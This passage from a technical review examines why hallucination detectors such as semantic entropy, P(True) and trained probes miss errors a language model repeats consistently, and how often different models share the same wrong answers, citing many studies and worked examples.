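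Harpers Ferry belongs in a separate set of questions, which would ask what state each of several dozen towns on either side of the border is in today. The model could do well on one set and badly on the other. For both sets, we would repeat the questions where the model persistently swaps the two states, this time allowing it to answer "I don't know". We would also ask them in reverse, such as which state has the sugar maple as its tree and Charleston as its capital. If the model names West Virginia, it has at least some of the right information, and the original error may be a slip.

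## Detecting errors from one model's own answers and internal states

The protocol above needs an answer key, which chatbot users usually don't have. Researchers have therefore built detectors that judge an answer from signals such as the model's probabilities, its other answers to the same question and its hidden states. Most of these detectors look for signs of uncertainty, but a model with a learned false association may show none.

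### Four ways to score an answer

Token probability is the signal that takes the least compute to obtain. The detector flags answers that the model gives a low probability. Long answers tend to have low probabilities even when the model has no serious alternative, so many detectors average the tokens' log-probabilities instead. Averaging can make a short answer look less likely than a long one that is about equally likely. Suppose a model gives "Virginia" and "West" 50% each as the first token, and gives "Virginia" 99% after "West". The two states are almost equally likely, but the average, converted back into a probability, is 0.50 for "Virginia" and 0.70 for "West Virginia".

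Another way to detect errors is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In the P(True) method, the model receives the question and the proposed answer and is asked to reply "True" or "False". The probability of "True" serves as a confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues also show the model other answers it has sampled and up to 20 solved examples. If a model strongly associates Harpers Ferry with Virginia, the same association may lead it to judge its own answer true.

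Agreement detectors sample several answers to one question and measure how much the answers differ. They need no training examples, and some need only the text of the answers. Probes must be trained on questions with known answers and may do worse on subjects outside that set, but they could detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known agreement detector is semantic entropy. To calculate it, Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Virginia" and "The town is in Virginia" form one group and "West Virginia" forms another. They use GPT-3.5 to check whether one answer implies another. Each new answer is compared with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.

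The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups

SE = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of group i. In the full version, this is the total probability of the sampled answers in the group, divided by the total for all groups. A discrete version uses the group's share of the samples instead, and performs about as well. The table uses the discrete version with invented samples. Its results are in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

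| Ten samples | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia 4, Maryland 3, West Virginia 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| Virginia 9, West Virginia 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Virginia 10 | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |
| West Virginia 10 | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

Ten wrong answers of "Virginia" get the same score as ten right answers of "West Virginia", so the score can't distinguish a learned error from knowledge. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model is certain, because a model that answers "Virginia" 90% of the time will give the same answer in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

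The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it flagged a correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. These averages cover every kind of wrong answer, so a detector could miss all the consistent errors and still score well if most errors vary from one sample to the next.

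### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan and colleagues classified an error as self-consistent if all fifteen random samples had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. To compare meanings, a small language model judged whether the answers implied each other.

They counted both kinds of error in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each, the larger model makes half as many errors, but the self-consistent share doubles from a quarter to a half.

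The total can stay steady even if larger models don't keep the same false associations. A larger model might correct some of the small model's repeated errors and repeat one wrong answer to questions where the small model's answers varied. The low sampling temperature also lets some weaker preferences pass the test.

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers, and each had as many right answers as wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

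| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

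Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 across the four models tested. Scores below 0.5 follow from how the errors were chosen. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, no wrong answer can have higher entropy than a right one. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, those ties count as half and the AUROC is 0.46.

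The other detectors don't measure agreement, so their results are more independent evidence. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which fits the earlier results on surname patterns and association-driven errors. But the probes stayed well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about whether a repeated answer is true.

When errors are rare, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.79 can flag many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 answers are unanimous and 50 of them are wrong. Such a detector might catch 36 of the 50 wrong answers but also flag 266 (28%) of the 950 right ones, so only about one flag in eight would be a real error.

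### Adding a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues improved the probes by bringing in another model, which they call a verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe learns to judge the answer from the verifier's hidden states. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

where λ, between 0 and 1, is whichever weight works best on a separate set of questions. Qwen2.5-14B was the verifier for the other models, and Llama-3.1-70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B.

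For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with probes trained on SciQ and from 0.73 to 0.83 with probes trained on TriviaQA. Across the four models and both question sets, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on one set and tested on the other.

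The choice of verifier mattered. This comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, for which its own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Best weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best weight for the first model's hidden states was zero. A large verifier may have learned more of the answers, but that can't explain everything, because the two small verifiers also helped slightly.

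The idea came from comparing errors across models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Here too, some of the difference may be because the larger model knew the right answer.

### Do detectors measure truth or agreement?

A detector that measures agreement will catch some errors better than others if the errors were themselves sorted by agreement. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this gap remains without that circularity. They drew three answers per question from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a wrong answer a "Ghost" if at least two of the three agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. Ghosts made up 59 to 77% of the errors in the two conventional models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

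As a detector, disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors. Darshan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive, because the detector was almost perfectly correlated with the measure they had used to sort errors into the two groups. When they kept the same groups but measured differences in the wording or meaning of the full responses, the AUROC gap between the groups shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. This only partly solves the problem, since both measures still compare samples with each other.

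A stricter test used one sample at a time from the other two models, LLaDA and Dream. These are diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text and fill in the words over many steps, so a single answer comes with a record of when the model settled on each word and how confident it was. A detector trained on these records had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 for Ghosts. For LLaDA, the AUROC was about 0.1 lower for Ghosts than for Flickering errors. For Dream, the difference was clear on only one of three question sets. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect even without comparing samples, but the difference is much smaller than the original gap.

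In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt instead of the random sample, such as by reordering multiple-choice options. They concluded that existing detectors mostly measure consistency rather than correctness. On one question about a pregnant patient, Llama-3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A consistency detector would flag the first model's answer and accept the second's, although both models made the same error on the original question.

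Two benchmarks on which models are similarly accurate can pose very different problems for a detector. Models answered 25 to 30% of the questions correctly on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. Their errors were mostly consistent on TruthfulQA, as one would expect from questions about popular misconceptions, and mostly random on Med-HALT. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 detection methods, they also found that the methods scored best on questions where the model would admit uncertainty.

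### Newer models and longer answers

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) on seven sets of tasks, usually with ten samples per question. The share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one meaning group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting errors on four of the seven sets and reached at most 0.62 on the others.

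This may be partly because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of checking whether each answer implied the other. Two answers that differ only in a year, or in the word "West", might be similar enough to fall into one group. The entropy would then be zero even though the answers disagreed.

Token probabilities still helped in some cases where all the samples fell into one group. On six of the seven sets, the median wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than the median right one. But 21 to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the set, scored lower than the median right answer. If the score carried no information, that share would be about 50%.

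In a long answer, one mistake can make the next look more certain. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared false claims that began a run of errors with those that directly followed another false claim. In four Qwen3 models, the later claims had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as common. Their low entropy may come from the model building on what it has just written rather than from an association in its weights. Asking about the claim in a new conversation would help distinguish the two.

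### When GPT-4.1 agrees with itself

Many systems treat agreement among sampled answers as a sign that an answer is safe to use. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the samples, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science problems, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

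On GPQA, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the results. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases (95% confidence interval 40 to 56%). Selecting these high-agreement results raised accuracy only to 52%, from 48% over all GPQA results.

The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was a little more accurate on the same questions and reached 80% agreement less often, on 62% of results, of which 36% were wrong. In a separate comparison, asking the mini model to reason step by step lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%. Agreement had a weak positive correlation with correctness in every model and condition, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

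Other signals did no better than agreement between samples. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the mini model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Agreement was more useful for saving money, because stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut their number by 60% without increasing the error rate.

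Many of the confident errors recurred across different people's prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, though on average only two or three people tried each one.

Some of these errors have causes other than learned false associations. GPQA requires reasoning, so a model can repeat a faulty argument as well as a false fact. It can also pick an option because of its position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and the mini model's for 35%. Some questions also appear to be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

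The design has other limits. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding reran the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent with each other than the mini model's, and the two models were equally accurate. All three models also date from early 2025 and answer without the built-in reasoning that most current models have.

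A small check on three of Anthropic's Claude models gave similar results. Ding sampled each model ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions, but could not control the temperature. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus, the largest of the three, reached that level of agreement most often, on 88% of the questions, but was less accurate than Sonnet.

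Ding also compared these models' wrong answers with GPT-4.1's. Among the questions GPT-4.1 also got wrong, Haiku chose the same option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 (67%), Sonnet on 10 of 14 (71%) and Opus on 6 of 12 (50%). The rates expected by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter, are about 31%, 38% and 27%. The excess for Opus could still be luck, and flawed questions may explain some of the matches.

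### Detectors built for confident errors

One response is to make a model's answers vary more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It proposes training the model on several answers with the same meaning, so that its responses vary more when it is uncertain. This could expose a guess that happened to come out the same in every sample. But a model that gives "Virginia" nearly all the probability might only learn to phrase that answer in more ways, which would not raise semantic entropy because it measures variation in meaning.

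*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead tests an answer by removing the most influential clue from the question. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The model wrongly picks Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. If the mention of Warner Bros. led the model to Clapton, removing it should let the model use the other clue to choose Stewart. When the original answer is right, removing the most influential clue should leave the model unsure.

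Tong and colleagues' detector measures how much each keyword favours the chosen answer over one alternative, removes the most influential keyword, and measures the rest again. A classifier then learns which patterns in these measurements go with errors. On questions about scientists where Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. Because the model knew these facts, its errors were slips rather than learned false associations. Tong and colleagues also did not test the detector on self-consistent errors alone.

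They classify errors that come from a false fact separately, as "wrong knowledge", and recommend checking those against outside evidence. Yet their detector scored 0.949 on TriviaQA, where they classed 48% of the errors as wrong knowledge and only 11% as distraction by a misleading clue. The detector may therefore work on false facts for reasons their theory doesn't cover, but the score combines all types of error.

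Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, did test repeated answers separately. Their method uses the gradient, the list of weight changes that would most quickly make the model's answer more probable. They calculate it for the last layer, add random noise to the numbers that represent the question, and calculate it again. The score is

S = |g| × (1 − cos(g, g′))

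where g and g′ are the gradients before and after the noise, |g| is the length of g, and the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. If g has a length of 2 and the cosine is 0.6, S is 0.8. With a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9, it is only 0.05. The theory is that many different passages support a true fact, so noise barely disturbs it, while a memorised error has narrower support.

For the separate test, Liew and colleagues drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and kept only questions with highly consistent answers, whether right or wrong. Their detector's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78 across three question sets and two Llama models. It beat the best alternative by about 0.12 on SQuAD but by less than 0.03 on the other two sets. Semantic entropy still scored 0.58 to 0.71, so the remaining answers probably varied more than Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. The comparison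 left out trained probes, the strongest single-model detectors in Tan and colleagues' tests.

Liew and colleagues warn that their detector may flag rare facts, which a model also has to memorise from a few passages. It seems just as likely to miss common falsehoods. If thousands of varied passages link Harpers Ferry with Virginia, that association has the broad support that facts have under the theory, and the detector could fail to flag it.

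## How often different models give the same wrong answer

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may well pick up some of the same false associations. Published figures for shared errors range from under 10% to 87%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Three ways to count shared errors

Two models can fail on the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. Both kinds of overlap also happen by chance, so the rate of either one means little until we know how often it would occur between unrelated models.

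Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would get 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 questions wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would choose the same one on 30 of those 90.

Now suppose the models fail together on 180 questions and give the same wrong answer on 108 of them. They fail together twice as often as chance predicts, and when they do, they agree 60% of the time instead of 33%. But each model repeats only 108 of the other's 300 errors, or 36%, the figure that matters if one model checks the other. A report on this pair could truthfully give the overlap as 18%, 36% or 60%.

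Open questions have no list of options, so the chance rate depends on which wrong answers each model tends to give. We calculate it by multiplying the two models' shares for each wrong answer and adding up the products. If the question is which state Harpers Ferry is in, 49 states are wrong, and two models that chose evenly among them would agree 1/49 of the time, or 2%. If each model's wrong answers were 50% Virginia, 30% Maryland and 20% Pennsylvania, the rate would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, even if the models answered independently.

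Either rate can be the right baseline. Agreement above 2% shows that the models have something in common, though it might only be a preference for nearby states. Agreement above 38% would suggest a more specific reason why they tend to give the same answer to the same question.

### Agreement on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering over 350 models. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the company HuggingFace. For every pair of models, it reports how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong.

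| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance rate is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Models with a common origin agreed more often. On HuggingFace, with other features held constant, two models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points on HuggingFace.

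Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question both got wrong. The figure was 97% for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can also process images, and the related Llama 3.1 70B. It was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, although Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public link between them. Similar training text alone could hardly produce agreement that close.

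Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that adjusts for accuracy, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts with the observed agreement, O, which is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. The agreement expected from independent models is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

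where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answers and k is the number of options. The score is (O − E)/(1 − E), so independent models score zero and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Then E is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, the score depends on how often their wrong answers match on that 10%. The table also shows error consistency, an older measure that counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

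| Same wrong answer when both fail | O | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
| A third of the time (chance) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.375 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.375 |

CAPA can distinguish these cases, but its score is positive even when the two models never give the same wrong answer, because they get the same questions right and wrong more often than independent models would. A higher score can therefore come from shared wrong answers or from being right and wrong on the same questions.

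Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar errors by this measure, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. All 130 models came from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim, Garg and colleagues used, so the two results are not independent.

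Agreement looks even higher in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't define this average, but it is probably the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option.

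If so, the chance rate is well above a third. A question that only one model gets wrong would score 100%, because that model's answer is the only wrong answer given. Two models that chose wrong options at random would average 67%, and three would average 63%. The 87% also isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm, which measures agreement between pairs of models. If all 15 models failed on a question and split 13 to 2 between two wrong options, 87% would have chosen the more popular one, but only 79 of the 105 pairs (75%) would agree.

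Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers conclude that ability matters more than which company made a model. But the grouping mostly reflects shared right answers. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the questions and Opus on 86.9%, so they must have given the same right answer on at least 77.4%.

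### Agreement on open answers

Llama-3.1-70B repeated 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, which looks much lower than the 60% on Helm. Tan and colleagues conclude from the 9.6% that such errors are often specific to one model. But that figure is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including any on questions Llama got right. If Llama had failed on only 30% of those questions, it would have consistently repeated Qwen's answer on about a third of the shared failures, which could be far above chance for open answers. The 9.6% therefore doesn't contradict the 60%.

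Other studies of open answers count only whether models fail on the same questions. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, and human annotators checked the answers. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions on which both hallucinated by the number on which at least one did. If two models' errors were unrelated and their error rates were a and b, this overlap would be

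ab/(a + b − ab)

The third column below applies this formula to the published error rates.

| Pair | Error rates | Overlap if unrelated | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 33.0%, 35.8% | 20.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | 57.7%, 54.8% | 39.1% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4 and its reasoning version | 65.4%, 53.0% | 41.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 80B and Qwen3 235B | 61.4%, 59.5% | 43.3% | 69.8% |

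The two Qwen models have the highest overlap, but the Claude models are furthest above chance, at about three times the expected rate.

GPT-5 had the lowest overlap with most other models, often below 35%, which Alansari and Luqman interpret as a sign that its errors are more distinct. Differences in hallucination rates explain some of the low overlap. GPT-5 hallucinated on 25% of the questions and Noon, an Arabic model, on 85%. Even if Noon had failed on every question that GPT-5 got wrong, their overlap would have been only 30%.

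The choice of questions also affects these figures. Alansari and Luqman kept 327 of the questions because at least three of the same 17 models had hallucinated on them, then wrote another 500 of the kinds that had led to hallucinations. A random set of Arabic questions could produce a different overlap.

Code makes it easier to see whether models invent the same thing, because a package name either exists or doesn't. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had models write programs in Rust, whose packages are called crates. Their detector flagged 22% of the crates in six models' programs as nonexistent. Many of the flagged names belong to modules, which are parts of a package or of Rust's standard library. Of these module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other flagged names.

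The module names are real names in the wrong place, and some may not be errors. The detector checks names that come before a double colon against a list of crates. A correct program can contain "thread::spawn" if it first imports the standard "thread" module, and "thread" was the name flagged most often.

Five of the ten most frequent names are real Rust names with an extra "t" in front, such as "thashset" and "ttcplistener". The detector may have misread tabs, which programmers write as "\t". A fault like this would look like an error that several models share.

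The other names include near misses such as "httpresponse" for "http-response". Of the frequent ones, 39% match names used elsewhere, such as "queryparser" from Python and "winuser" from Windows. Models that had all read Python code could easily make the same mistake of using a Python name in Rust. Ravichander and colleagues similarly traced hallucinated Python package names to text where those names were correct.

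### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models can agree on an answer even when there is no fact to learn. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families make up concepts, write four-option questions about them, and mark one option as correct. One question asks which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist. Each model then answered all the questions with the options shuffled.

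For half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a paragraph about its imaginary concept and based the question on it, but the answering models never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried to guess 340 of the answers themselves.

| Who answered | Question alone | Question based on a hidden paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers | 35% | 55% |
| The models, on average | 54% | 86% |

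The percentages leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Models did better on their own questions and those from other models in their family when there was no paragraph, but this advantage mostly disappeared when there was one.

Some of the agreement comes from clues in the options. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. Always choosing the longest option would therefore do about as well as the researchers did, but well below 86%. Choosing the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as free text also did no better than the researchers.

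The answer options can't explain all of the agreement, because some remained when Zhou and colleagues asked four GPT models the same questions without them. GPT-4o, one of the four, scored how closely the models' answers matched the original options. The scores were well above zero, and higher for questions based on a paragraph. A more independent judge would make this check stronger.

None of the models can have learned a false fact about the Peterson interaction. They agree because they make up answers in similar ways. Two models that both place Harpers Ferry in Virginia could also be making the same guess. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a learned false association than one model giving the same wrong answer across many wordings of a question.

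### Common text and copied outputs

Zhou and colleagues think that similar training text is the main reason for this agreement. Older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance on the imaginary questions. GPT-NeoX learned from about 240 billion tokens, while recent models learn from around ten trillion and share largely the same websites, books and code with each other. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well without instruction tuning as with it, so the agreement must come mostly from pretraining.

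The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Google searches for more than 90% of the invented concepts found nothing relevant. If shared text is the cause, the models must generalise from it in similar ways to things it doesn't mention.

The comparison with older models also fits two other explanations. Recent models may agree because they have learned from each other's outputs, either on the web or in collections of chatbot conversations that developers use for training. The older models date from before ChatGPT, when the web contained much less chatbot text. They may also be bad at multiple-choice questions.

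Models from the same company agree more often, but this doesn't show whether the cause is shared training text or training on other models' outputs, since a company may reuse both. For this reason, Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer, though this doesn't exclude cases where one company trained on another's outputs.

### Attractive options and favourite letters

Many models can choose the same wrong option without any of them having learned a false fact. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand implied meaning in Indian languages, and some of its questions include a wrong option that takes the sentence literally. The models chose this option in 59.1% of their errors, compared with 33.3% by chance. If two models chose the literal option independently at this rate and split their other errors evenly between the other two wrong options, they would give the same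 answer in 43% of the cases where both were wrong, ten points more than by chance.

A model can favor some answer options even without seeing the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, repeating each 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too and just asked it to choose from the list, it still strongly preferred particular answers, sometimes the same ones as before.

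Wrong options written by one model may also attract other models. When researchers asked several models to write wrong answers for existing questions, the models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled the human-written ones, according to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026). Models could therefore agree more often on a test with options written by a model than on one written by people.

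A bias toward one letter can have the same effect. Suppose two models guess independently, each choosing A 80% of the time and splitting the rest evenly among B, C and D. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the models will agree on about 74% of the questions that both get wrong. This is higher than the average on Helm, even though the guesses don't depend on what the options mean.

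In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for preferences for particular answer letters in 24 models. Each model answered 500 questions four times, with the options shifted by one letter each time. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct option, not the content of the question. Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

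Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. This left a weak pattern that depended on a few models, including two pairs of closely related ones. Ali measured whether models failed on the same questions, not whether they chose the same wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how much of the 60% on Helm comes from letter preferences. Most of the 24 models had weaker preferences than Llama-3.2-1B. The chance rates in Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models accounted for letter preferences.

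### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, models that know the right answer will all seem to make the same mistake. Bradley compared 37 models' answers on a test of over 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. These are extreme cases, and Bradley notes that most of the answers in the key are correct. On the 160 questions that every model got wrong, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23% (roughly the chance level) to 100%.

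Errors in a test's answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions that every model answers correctly. Suppose also that when any two models both make a genuine error, they give the same answer 40% of the time.

| Pair | Marked wrong for both models | Of these, faulty keys | Same "wrong" answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 400 | 20 | 20 + 0.4 × 380 = 172 | 43% |
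| Two strong models | 60 | 20 | 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 36 | 60% |

Strong models agree more only because they make fewer real mistakes. Nobody has measured how much of the trend in the leaderboard data comes from this, but checking the answer keys for questions that accurate models miss would be a good start.

Models can also give the same "wrong" answer because their format or convention differs from the answer key's. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format. On another problem, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key used kilojoules per gram for the same quantity. The other three answers also came from shared assumptions or conventions rather than separate arithmetic errors.

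Manrique and colleagues found that, of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two referred to a document the models didn't have and one was about a ruling too recent for their training text. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and models tended to choose a specific option instead. These problems are a simpler explanation for at least some of the shared errors on the test, which Manrique and colleagues describe as misconceptions.

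### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists a test for each explanation. They can overlap, since an option may be attractive because of what models have read.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Letter preference | Rotate the options | Models keep the letter and change the answer |
| Attractive option | Remove the options, or show them without the question | Agreement falls without options, or persists without the question |
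| Faulty key | Recheck every "wrong" answer that several models give | The answer turns out to be right |
| Common training text | Train models on texts that differ only in whether they contain the false pairing | Only models that saw the pairing agree on the error |
| Other models' outputs | Train copies of a model with and without another model's outputs | Only the copy with the outputs repeats that model's errors |

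Rechecking answer keys is practical even for large tests. *The Shared Word* (2026), which used a set of Dutch word puzzles, had 18,866 different answers marked wrong, too many to review in full. It checked all of those from a few models, then every other one that had come up at least six times, added the valid answers to the key, and rescored all the models.

The effect of training text is harder to test because the comparisons in this section all used finished models, which differ in size, text, tuning and date all at once. Researchers could adapt the earlier experiments with controlled text by training two models on separate collections and adding the same false statement to both, to one, or to neither. This would show whether a shared falsehood is enough to make models give the same wrong answer, but not how often that happens with commercial models.

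We could ask several models an open question about which state Harpers Ferry is in today, in ten wordings, and keep only the models that wrongly answer "Virginia" almost every time. We could then ask those models about invented towns with similar names. If they place those towns in Virginia too, they probably share a default answer. If they name various states instead, they are more likely to share a false association with Harpers Ferry itself. Searching any of their training text that is public could then help find the source of that association.

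## Checking with a second model or an outside source

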